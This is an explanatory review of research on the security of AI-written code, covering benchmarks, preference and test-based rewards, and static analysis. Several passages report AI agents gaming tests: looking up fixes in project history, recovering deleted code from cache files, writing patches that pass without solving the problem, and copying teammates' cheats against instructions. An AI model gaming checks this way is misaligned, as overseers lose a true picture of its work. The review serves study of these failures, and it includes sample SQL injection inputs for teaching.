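In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, an independent research organisation, reported tests of four recent models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) on 200 programming tasks. The models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose.

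Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding security flaws, commissioned and paid for the study, so it had an interest in the result. Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security* states that The Weather Report kept full control of the design and conclusions. Checkmarx gives the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, not of all answers, which would make the joint pass rate roughly 20% to 34%. That is not very different.

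Half of Kabanov's method came from SusVibes, a benchmark from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers chose features of open-source Python projects that developers had written with a security flaw, which someone later fixed. They removed each feature and asked a coding agent, an AI model that can search a project, edit files and run commands, to write it again. The request described what the feature should do but didn't mention security. *Is AI Coding Safe?*, from Endor Labs, another security company, reports results for newer agents. Some of these agents had looked up the fix in the project's history, so Endor Labs added a check for this kind of cheating.

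The largest recent test is LSCBench, which Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built from 150 real flaws and presented in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Its 450 tasks cover seven languages and range from filling in one function to rebuilding a large part of a project. Six agents wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was one of the six tested, but it finished in the middle.

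Results are much better for single functions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks in five languages.

| Benchmark | Tested by | Assistant | Working code | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 12% |
| SusVibes | Endor Labs | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 63% | 17% |
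| SusVibes | Endor Labs | Cursor with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 13% |
| SusVibes | Endor Labs | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 8% |
| LSCBench | Wu and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 25% |
| CWEval | Santos de Moura and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a joint pass rate of 66% on CWEval and 13% on SusVibes, so no single figure describes how secure a model's code is. On SusVibes, the agent that most often wrote working code was also the least secure of those in the table.

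Two other benchmarks have fewer results for recent models. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 105 tasks from C and C++ projects. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a joint pass rate of 23.8%, though false alarms may have lowered this figure because a program also failed if a static analysis tool reported a new problem in it. In BaxBench, the task is to write the complete server side of a web application. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that the benchmark's attacks succeeded against around half of the programs that worked, but that result is from 2025.

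The researchers chose tasks in which a flaw is easy to introduce, and many programs involve no such tasks, so these rates do not mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. The rates are also weak evidence about whether AI models are worse than people. For SusVibes, the researchers selected only features whose original developers had introduced a flaw, so those developers' joint pass rate would be zero.

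### Whether newer models are safer

Santos de Moura and colleagues compared three successive versions from each of seven model families. In every family, the newest version wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first. For OpenAI's main models, the gap between the functionality and security pass rates fell from about 30 percentage points with GPT-4o to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol, though it had been smaller, at about 10 points, with GPT-5. An earlier study, *Smarter, but Not Safer* by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, found that the gap narrowed only slightly for GPT and Claude models and not at all for Llama.

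The gap between how often code works and how often it is also secure can stay the same while the code becomes safer. From Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that were both working and secure rose from about 38% to 66%. The gap remained close to 30 points, but the share of working programs with a security flaw fell from about 44% to 30%.

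Veracode, which sells a code scanner, reports almost no progress. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in the company's first report. Each of its 80 tasks is a single function with part of the code replaced by a comment that describes what the missing part should do. The tasks cover four languages and four flaws:

- SQL injection, in which a user's input changes a database query
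- cross-site scripting, in which the input adds a script to a web page
- log injection, in which a line break in the input forges an entry in a log
- weak cryptography

Veracode then checks the completed function with its own static analysis tool. It tests whether the code compiles but not whether it works correctly, so 56% is not the share of functions that both pass the analysis and work correctly.

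The flat average depends heavily on which flaws were tested. Across all the models, the pass rate was 87% for cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, but 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. A model that passed every task in the first two categories and failed every task in the last two would score 50%, and six of the 11 models in the latest round scored between 50% and 53%. The tasks also leave out the rest of the program, so the model often cannot tell whether a value came from a user. A careful programmer might sanitize the value anyway, but part of the low score reflects missing context. Santos de Moura and colleagues covered 31 types of weakness and ran attacks against the code, which makes their evidence of improvement more convincing.

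### The argument that approval preserves flaws

The argument that assistants inherit insecure code from approval has three premises: people who approve code rarely notice whether it is secure, a reward model learns to reward only what they noticed, and further training pushes the assistant towards whatever that model scores highly. If all three are true, security flaws learned in pretraining persist or become more common.

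There is good evidence that ordinary raters miss security flaws. The developers in CodePrefBench usually missed the difference between a secure and a vulnerable program, even though they were asked to judge security. But a company can hire specialists or use AI judges, which did far better than the developers on the same pairs. The premise that raters miss security flaws is therefore strong for forum voters and users who accept suggestions, but uncertain for raters at large AI companies, who may have had unpublished instructions or training.

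Reward models pick up superficial features of approved answers, as StackLLaMA's did with empty code blocks. But a reward model is usually built from a pretrained language model, which already encodes some information about security and may favour safe code without learning to do so from raters. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues' small preference models still did fairly well on the security pairs without instructions to consider security, though they had learned from synthetic examples rather than people's votes. With enough votes from people who are indifferent to a flaw, a reward model's scores should stop depending on that flaw, but nobody has shown how quickly that happens, so this is probably the weakest step in the argument.

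It is much clearer that models learn whatever behaviour is rewarded. Cursor's Composer model learned to issue invalid commands when doing so avoided a penalty. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that user feedback alone could shift a small model towards insecure code, although the feedback was deliberately malicious and so unlike ordinary approval. The main objection is that companies combine several rewards and correct the ones that go wrong, as Cursor did, but they are less likely to notice a security flaw than an invalid command.

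The joint pass rates fit the conclusion that flaws persist, but the general trend on CWEval does not suggest that they grow. Some individual flaws have nevertheless become more common. In one task, earlier models searched for the user's pattern as plain text, whereas the newest models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat it as a regular expression, a small language for describing patterns. An attacker who controls both the pattern and the text can then make the search run for an extremely long time. A rater might well prefer the more flexible search, which would make this a case of amplification. But the change could just as easily come from new training data or from the models' greater ability to write complicated code.

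### Insecure code that models copy

Pretraining is the most obvious alternative source of the flaws. Wu and colleagues had security experts examine 120 failed attempts, and the experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the flaw. Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more often than any other model. Raters' choices between two answers cannot teach a model the exact lines of an old open-source project, so in these cases the flaw almost certainly came from the pretraining data.

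Flaws shared by many models are harder to interpret. On CWEval, nearly every working program that wrote a message to a log was vulnerable to log injection, whichever company had trained the model. Cannavale and colleagues blame insecure habits in the training data, which the companies largely share. But the companies' raters are probably alike too, and few people who read a line of logging code think about forged entries, so training on their approval could produce the same result.

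How often a pattern appears in the training data does not fully explain whether models write it. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that models write what they have seen most often. Its example is database queries built by joining pieces of text, which allow SQL injection. It says that safe queries are much rarer in the training data, especially in older code. Yet it also reports that models avoided SQL injection in 82% of its tasks. If its account of the data is right, something other than frequency must have taught the models to prefer the safe pattern. They could have learned this from tutorials and warnings in the training data, or from later training, including preference training by raters who recognised this well-known flaw.

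Models also copy from the project they are working on. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this with 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects. They removed code where a memory flaw had once occurred and asked agents to write it again. The agents received one of two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one where it did not. The task itself was the same in both.

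All five agents did worse with the insecure version, by 35 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%, where success meant that the project compiled and a known attack failed. The drop also affected more recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In another experiment, the agents wrote a new web application alongside finished ones that they did not need for the task. Compared with having no other applications present, insecure ones lowered the joint pass rate by 3.4 points and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

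This experiment isolates one cause better than any other in the debate, because only the code surrounding the model's work changed. It shows that existing code can lead a model to write a flaw without further training. It does not show why the models imitate their surroundings so readily. Pretraining may be responsible, since it rewards a model for continuing text in the same manner, but human approval may be too, since raters and users like code that fits the project. When Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the existing style, the harm from insecure surrounding code increased, and for GLM 5.3 it doubled from 4.5 to 9 points.

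### Requests that leave security out

Models may be able to write secure code but fail to do so because the prompt doesn't ask for it. Wu and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to every task, asking for code that was also secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Joint pass rate without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 46% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21% | 38% |
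| Qwen3.8-Max | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 19% |

The sentence hardly changed how often the code worked, so three of the models evidently could already have written safer code. But more than half of their answers still failed. The sentence helped least with flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a page may reveal.

Kabanov found a smaller benefit. A general security instruction added only 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks set in real projects. Asking the model to list likely attacks before writing code raised the joint pass rate to between 43% and 49%. A security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%, but used four to five times as much computation. In some cases a model named the right defence in its plan and then wrote code without it. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, calls this difference between knowing a secure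 practice and using it the "knowledge-actuation gap".

More specific requests can expose problems in the tests themselves. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave a model the security requirements for each of 59 tasks. The share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%, but the joint pass rate did not improve significantly. The stricter programs often failed functional tests that assumed values the task had never stated. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on SusVibes, where hints about the likely flaw made code more secure but lowered functional correctness by 7 points.

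These results show that the lack of a security instruction matters, but they do not rule out approval as a cause. People rarely mention security when they ask for code, and a good assistant would handle it without a reminder. If raters had consistently preferred secure answers to ordinary requests, training should have made secure code the default.

### Rewards from tests

Much of the training of recent coding models uses verifiable rewards, which a check such as a test suite computes without human judgment. If the suite contains only functional tests, the empty trust manager and the key store earn the same reward. Because this reward, like the raters' approval, doesn't depend on security, it can preserve flaws in the same way.

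Both kinds of reward favour security when a program cannot work without it. Some websites recognise a logged-in user by a signed token, and the program that checks the signature should accept only the signing method it expects. On CWEval, 73% of the working Go programs for this task and 71% of the C programs had a flaw, compared with 4% of the Python ones. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that the Python library does not read a token unless the programmer names the method, so code that leaves it out fails immediately. Nearly all working Python examples would therefore include the safe setting, as would any answer that passed a test or satisfied a user.

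*SecureVibe* (2026) reports that further training on a mixture of security tasks, meant to add what ordinary rewards omit, raised coding agents' scores by 10.9 points on SusVibes and 4.8 points on BaxBench. Security improved even for types of flaw that were not in the training tasks. The agents could therefore learn something about security that their earlier training had not taught them, but the result does not show whether raters, tests or both caused this gap.

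A well-known experiment seems to show that training on human approval makes faulty code harder to spot. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model with a reward model that has learned from people's choices. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. Training did not make the model better at the programming problems, but it raised the rate at which people accepted its faulty programs as correct by 18.3 percentage points. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-examined the experiment.

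For the programming problems, however, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, not on anyone's opinion. A program that handled only easy cases could do well in training and also look right to someone with a few minutes to try it. The result is therefore better evidence about weak tests than about approval, and it concerns functional correctness, not security.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also found faults in the training. The software cut off about a third of the programming problems before the model had seen the whole text. It also limited answers to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. The cutting was worse in the other half of the original experiment, which used questions about stories. In more than 85% of cases, the shortened story did not contain enough information to answer the question.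 When Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the reward model the full story and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They did not repeat the programming half or the tests with people, so the 18.3-point increase may be real, but its size is doubtful.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

A direct test would compare a base model, which has only been pretrained, with a copy that has also had preference training. None of these studies does this, so none is decisive. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared released versions of the same family, but between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have changed the pretraining data, the raters, the tests and how much the model reasons before it answers. Any of these changes could have made the code safer or introduced a new flaw.

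Base models follow instructions poorly and would write fewer working programs, so the researchers should compare the share of working programs that have a security flaw. They would also need to train several copies of the same base model: one on ordinary preferences, one on functional tests, and one on the preferences of people who know how to look for flaws. All the models would receive the same requests, with no mention of security.

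If ordinary preference training raised the share of code with security flaws, approval would be making the problem worse. If the share stayed the same, as in the earlier example of a model that kept writing insecure code 45% of the time, the flaws could be inherited from approval or from pretraining data. Both could be true, because pretraining can introduce flaws that approval then fails to remove. In that case, the copy trained by knowledgeable raters would show how many of the flaws better-informed approval could have removed.

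## Tests that run the code

Another way to judge code is to run it and check whether it does what it should. The result doesn't depend on whether the code is short, popular or well explained. But tests check only the cases someone chose, and most cover only ordinary use, so a program can pass them all and still be open to attack.

### From program to verdict

The test software first places the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or hostile code can't damage anything else. Researchers often use Docker, which packages a program with its own files and libraries. The test software then runs the program on an input and compares the output with the expected one. A program that doesn't finish within a time limit fails. Most benchmarks count a program as correct only if it passes every test.

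Functional and security tests follow the same steps but use different inputs. Suppose an online shop needs a function that takes a customer's name and returns their email address. A programmer might build the database query by joining pieces of text:

`"SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

The single quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. A safer version puts a placeholder in the query and sends the name separately:

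`"SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = ?"`

The database then treats any input as a name, even if it looks like part of a query. The table shows how the two versions respond to four inputs.

| Name entered | Joined text | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| `Alice` | Alice's address | Alice's address |
| `Zoe`, who is not a customer | Nothing | Nothing |
| `O'Brien` | Database error | O'Brien's address |
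| `' OR '1'='1` | Every customer's address | Nothing |

Both versions pass functional tests that use only Alice and Zoe. The last input is an attack. Its opening quotation mark ends the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the query: `WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'`. The second condition is always true, so the query returns every address. A security test enters this text and fails the program if it returns any address.

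O'Brien is an ordinary customer whose name exposes the same flaw, so a thorough functional test could catch it. The programmer might then fix the error by doubling every quotation mark, the normal way to write one inside text in a query. This also stops the attack in the database SQLite. But in MySQL's default settings, a backslash changes the meaning of the quotation mark after it, so an attacker can enter `\' OR 1=1 #` and get every address again. The repaired program would pass all four tests in the table and still be insecure.

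### Attacks written as tests

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), one of the benchmarks used to compare successive models, runs functional and security tests on the same program. The model receives a description of a function and sometimes a few examples, with no mention of security. The researchers also wrote at least two solutions to each task, including an insecure one that passes the functional tests but fails a security test and a secure one that passes every test. This confirms that working code can contain the flaw and that a programmer can avoid it without breaking the function.

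The security tests check the outcome of an attack, so they work however the model wrote the code. For SQL injection, they can check whether the attack changed data it should not have. For inputs designed to make a program run extremely long, they set a time limit. For C programs, the AddressSanitizer tool reports any attempt to read or write outside the permitted memory.

Testing whether the same program both works and is secure prevents a model from scoring well by avoiding the difficult part of the task, since a function that does nothing is usually secure. Peng and colleagues tested a small CodeLlama model that other researchers had trained with SafeCoder, a method for making models write safer code. On separate benchmarks for function and security, the training had seemed to make the code safer without making it less likely to work. On CWEval, the training halved the share of programs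 that worked, from 31% to 15%, and the share that were both working and secure fell from 14% to 7%. The model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive operations instead of performing them safely.

Santos de Moura and colleagues call code that passes CWEval's functional tests "functionally plausible". This term is more accurate than "correct" because a limited set of tests cannot cover every input.

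A model can give a different answer each time, so researchers collect several programs for each task. If *c* of *n* programs pass both kinds of test, the joint pass rate for *k* attempts is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over all the tasks. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*, so the formula gives the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen programs is both working and secure. If three of ten programs pass, the rate is 30% for one attempt but 92% for five. Someone with five programs would still have to work out which one was secure, so the figure for one attempt is closer to ordinary use.

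*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whole web applications. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 kinds of application with each of 14 web frameworks. The test software starts each finished application in Docker and sends it requests over the network, as a user would. Security experts wrote the attacks used in the tests, then refined them by trying them on programs written by people and by GPT-4o.

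One task is to write an online calculator that returns 7 for `1 + 2*3`. The quickest solution in Python passes the user's text to `eval`, a function that runs any Python expression. This gives the right answers but also runs an attacker's code. One attack sends an expression that runs `whoami`, a system command that prints the name of the current account. If the reply contains "root", the name of the administrator's account, the attack has worked. Another attack tries to create a file named `danger.txt`, and the test software checks whether the file exists.

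Some flaws don't show in any reply, so the researchers also search the application's database for passwords stored as plain text.

The secure calculators were about 15% longer than the vulnerable ones, because they had to check the expression before evaluating it. Across all the tasks, secure programs were about 6% longer, so a preference for short code could favour insecure programs here too.

### What tests leave out

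A successful attack proves that a program has a flaw, but a program that withstands every attack tried may still have flaws. Vero and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on security. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) supports this with new, automatically generated attacks on the same applications. With these attacks, more than twice as many programs counted as insecure, even though the attacks did not specifically check for plain-text passwords, which BaxBench does.

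Attacks can also produce false alarms. In both sets, attacks that tried to exhaust a server's resources often depended on how the program handled large amounts of data, which the task had not specified. In some cases, the true joint pass rate could therefore be higher than the measured rate.

Weak randomness is hard to detect in a single run. Suppose a website creates password-reset codes with Python's `random` module. The codes look unpredictable and work as intended, but an attacker who sees enough of the generator's output can calculate what comes next. A test would have to collect hundreds of values and reconstruct the generator's internal state, so it is much easier to find the flaw by reading the line that calls `random`.

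A missing limit on login attempts causes a similar problem. A login page with no limit still correctly rejects one wrong password, so a test has to submit many to show that an attacker can keep guessing. The test's author has to decide how many attempts are too many, because the original request rarely gives a number.

Even a well-designed security test can miss a closely related flaw. A test can catch the empty trust manager by starting a server with an untrusted certificate and checking that the program refuses to connect. But this test would not catch a program that fails to check the name on the certificate, a flaw Mousavi and colleagues found in every connection program. Catching that flaw requires another server with a valid certificate for a different name.

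Coding agents now write many tests themselves. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes that five coding agents had made to test files in public projects, and found weak or missing checks in 80.2% of them. For example, a test might call the email lookup and pass as long as the function doesn't crash. Such a test can still catch some errors, but the number of test files is a poor measure of how thoroughly a program has been tested.

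### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI tool reads a description of the problem and writes a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) give an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. When a user turned off automatic evaluation, the library rejected ordinary points with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". One AI tool's patch skipped the check in this mode. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library now also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The empty trust manager clears a certificate error in the same way, by skipping the check.

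The researchers studied passing patches from three AI tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran the rest of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed. They also used an AI model to write tests that would pass with either the tool's patch or the developers' patch and fail with the other, and found that 29.6% of the tools' patches behaved differently from the developers'. A difference is not necessarily an error. The researchers examined 77 of these differing patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong. From this, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

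*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies a stricter standard. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. They judged each patch as if deciding whether to accept it, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They would have accepted only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that they would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

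Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others were only untidy, so the rejections do not mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. The agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Better models or a round of revision might narrow the gap.

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. Some tests require details missing from the task description, while others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

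### Tests as rewards

When tests provide a verifiable reward, the model usually writes several programs for each task. The test software gives each program a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares the programs with each other. In its usual form, it calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

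Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight versions of the email lookup. Four work but join text, two work and use a placeholder, and two don't work. With functional tests alone, all six working programs get an advantage of +0.58 and the two failures get −1.73, so the reward doesn't favour using a placeholder over joining text. If the developers add the injection attack as a test, the two secure programs get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58.

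If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A security test therefore helps only if the model sometimes writes a secure version. Rewards for security can also come from methods that don't run attacks. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a second model to identify the secure and vulnerable parts of each program.

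Training data that passed functional tests can contain security flaws. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 patches from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. The data included only patches that had passed their tests. On a case described in the task, 19.4% of the patches gave a different result from the reference solution, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be real errors. One of these removed an OAuth server's checks that the connection was encrypted and that the request used the expected signature method. In another training set, a patch sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website despite a setting meant to prevent this.

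In other AI reviews, the share of real errors ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person checked the labels. The examples are still clear evidence that a program can do better on functional tests by dropping a security check.

### Training on weak and stronger tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured what happens when a model trains on tests that accept wrong programs. The experiment used MBPP, a standard set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small model, on 250 problems, rewarding half of the copies using the original tests and half using the extra tests, with everything else the same. Zhang ran each version five times and preregistered the main comparison, fixing the method and the standard for success before collecting the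 results.

After 400 training steps, Zhang used the extra kind of test to evaluate both groups of models on 292 problems they had not trained on. The models trained on the stronger tests did better by only 0.20 percentage points (90% confidence interval: −0.42 to 0.74), well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

The original tests did reward many wrong programs. Before training, Zhang had identified problems whose tests were weak by checking 16 of the untrained model's answers to each problem. On these problems, 46% of the programs that earned a reward during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others. This inexpensive check could help developers find weak tests before they pay for training.

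Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and found real errors in 47.57%. The others failed because the tests rejected correct code or used invalid inputs, because the program followed a different convention or ran into a resource limit, or for reasons that remained unclear. The percentage depends partly on the rules for classifying errors, and fell from 69% as Zhang revised those rules. When Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, the figures were 45% and 63%.

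Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made rather than teaching it new ones. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong was about the same at the start of training as later. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the untrained models' programs that passed the weak tests produced the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' programs did. On the problem with the most errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one trick. Approval can preserve a security flaw in a similar way.

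The small gap offers limited reassurance because both groups improved by only about two to three points on new MBPP problems and less on the other set, which left little room for a large difference. The confidence interval includes gaps of up to about a third of the average improvement. The experiment also used small models and simple problems, and it measured functional errors, not security flaws.

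In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on tasks from real projects and also found no clear benefit from catching more wrong programs. At least 26.1% of the passing patches they checked were wrong. They added tests that caught about a quarter of these, but training with the new tests made no detectable difference on other tasks. Most of the wrong patches still earned a reward, so the result does not show that rewarding them is harmless.

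Repairing or removing tasks whose tests rejected correct code raised scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks. Among the tasks that the untrained model never solved, 74% had such a test. One test used a private function that the task description did not name. For one task, adding a sentence stating the missing requirement raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven out of eight. Overly strict tests could also penalise secure code, for example by requiring a program to accept an input that a careful programmer would reject.

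### Gaming the tests

A model can pass a test without doing the work the test is meant to check. One patch that Rajan examined skipped a step only for the exact value used in the test. Another checked for the test's random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table.

The number of tasks that seem open to such tricks depends on which model tries to exploit them. In a separate experiment, Rajan asked AI models to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. A patch counted as a success if it passed the tests and behaved differently from the developers' fix, so some of the differences may have been harmless. Writing better tests was difficult. An AI model wrote new tests to block the tricks, but 61.9% of them rejected the correct solution.

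Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how a commercial assistant gamed its tasks during training. For some tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a working project, asked the model to write it again and rewarded it for passing the project's tests. As the model improved, it found ways to recover the missing code. In one case, it found a leftover cache file from a Python type checker, worked out the file's format and read the signature of a deleted function. In another, it converted compiled Java code back into readable code to reconstruct the interface of an outside library.

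The finished code may have worked, but passing the tests no longer showed that the model could write the feature itself. Cursor found the problem by using monitoring tools, which suggests that developers need to check how a model reached its answer as well as whether the answer passed.

Gaming can also spread between agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that a correct program failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to write code just to pass that test. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

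The label was part of the reason agents copied the cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Agents could also see a working method in the record, which may explain why rejection did not stop them. An honest agent's warning about the faulty test helped more, cutting cheats from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84 in one comparison.

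The models differed greatly. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no honest program could pass the faulty test, so the percentages do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But the experiments show that a test result can become an approval signal. Agents copied code more readily when it was recorded as having passed, much as Stack Overflow voters tended to favour answers that askers had already accepted.

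### What tests add to approval

Tests make better use of expert knowledge than votes do. A specialist's downvote barely affects a popular answer, but if the specialist writes an attack as a test, that test can fail every program with the flaw, however many people like it. Developers can rerun the test whenever the code or a library changes. Tests also catch many functional errors that readers miss, even when the explanation is persuasive.

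But a test suite can miss a flaw that nobody thought to look for, just as a person approving code can. To write a test that rejects the empty trust manager, someone must already know that the program should refuse an untrusted certificate.

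## Static analysis and formal proof

Some flaws that tests rarely trigger, such as predictable password-reset codes, are easy to spot by reading the source code. Static analysis tools automate this reading and can apply one rule to thousands of programs. However, they use only the code to determine whether a suspicious line is dangerous, and they are often wrong.

### Patterns and data tracking

The simplest tools search for known bad patterns. Bandit, a free tool for Python, has rules for weak cryptography and for risky calls such as `eval`. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives an example of a program that Bandit flags because it sets `formula = "a + b"` and then calls `eval(formula)`. The paper calls this a risky shortcut, and it is poor style. But an attacker cannot change the text, which is fixed in the program, so the alarm is a false positive, meaning an alarm on sound code.

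Other tools track data from where it enters a program to where it could do harm. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) contrasts Bandit with CodeQL, GitHub's analyser, which can find flaws that depend on how data moves through a program. CodeQL turns the program into a database and runs queries on it. A query for SQL injection lists the places where untrusted data enters, the operations where it is dangerous, and the steps that make it safe.

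The table follows such a query through a web version of the email lookup.

| Line | Code | Values treated as untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `name = request.args["name"]` | `name` |
| 2 | `key = name.strip()` | `name`, `key` |
| 3 | `query = "SELECT email FROM customers WHERE name = '" + key + "'"` | `name`, `key`, `query` |
| 4 | `rows = db.execute(query)` | Alarm: `query` reaches the database |

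If the programmer uses a placeholder, the text of the query contains no untrusted data and the tool stays silent.

If the programmer keeps the joined text but adds a line before it that stops the program unless `key` consists only of letters, the attack no longer works, because it needs a quotation mark. A tool whose rules don't list this check as a safeguard still raises the alarm, which is now a false positive.

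The same method can also miss a real flaw, which is called a false negative. For example, the website might safely store each new customer's name, but a monthly report might later join the stored names into a query. If the tool treats only web requests as untrusted, it finds no path from untrusted input to that query, even though an attacker could have registered under a name written to alter it. Treating everything in the database as untrusted would catch this flaw but would also raise more false alarms.

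### Proof with a solver

Neither method does arithmetic on every possible input. A solver such as Z3 can, because it searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, apply it to a common line of C:

`int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));`

The line reserves memory for *n* whole numbers of 4 bytes each. If the program calculates the size with 32 bits, any result of 2³² or more wraps round and starts again from zero. The researchers ask Z3 whether any *n* gives a size smaller than *n* itself. One answer is *n* = 2³⁰ + 1:

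4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which wraps round to 4.

The program reserves 4 bytes, enough for one number, and then tries to store more than a billion numbers. The input value that causes this is called a witness, and anyone can check it.

A solver can also prove that a bad state is impossible. If the program first rejects every *n* above 2³⁰ − 1, the size is at most 2³² − 4 and never wraps, so Z3 finds no witness. Such a proof requires a condition that covers every case of wrapping. The researchers' condition can find a flaw but can't prove that a program has none, because it misses some cases. For example, when *n* = 2³¹ − 1, the size wraps to 2³² − 4, which is larger than *n*.

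A proof holds only under the assumptions given to the solver. Most 64-bit computers calculate this size with 64 bits, so *n* = 2³⁰ + 1 requests about 4 gigabytes instead of overflowing. The formula allows any value of *n*, but the rest of the program may limit it. A witness therefore proves that the calculation can go wrong under those assumptions, but not that an attacker can exploit the program.

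### Proven flaws in AI-written code

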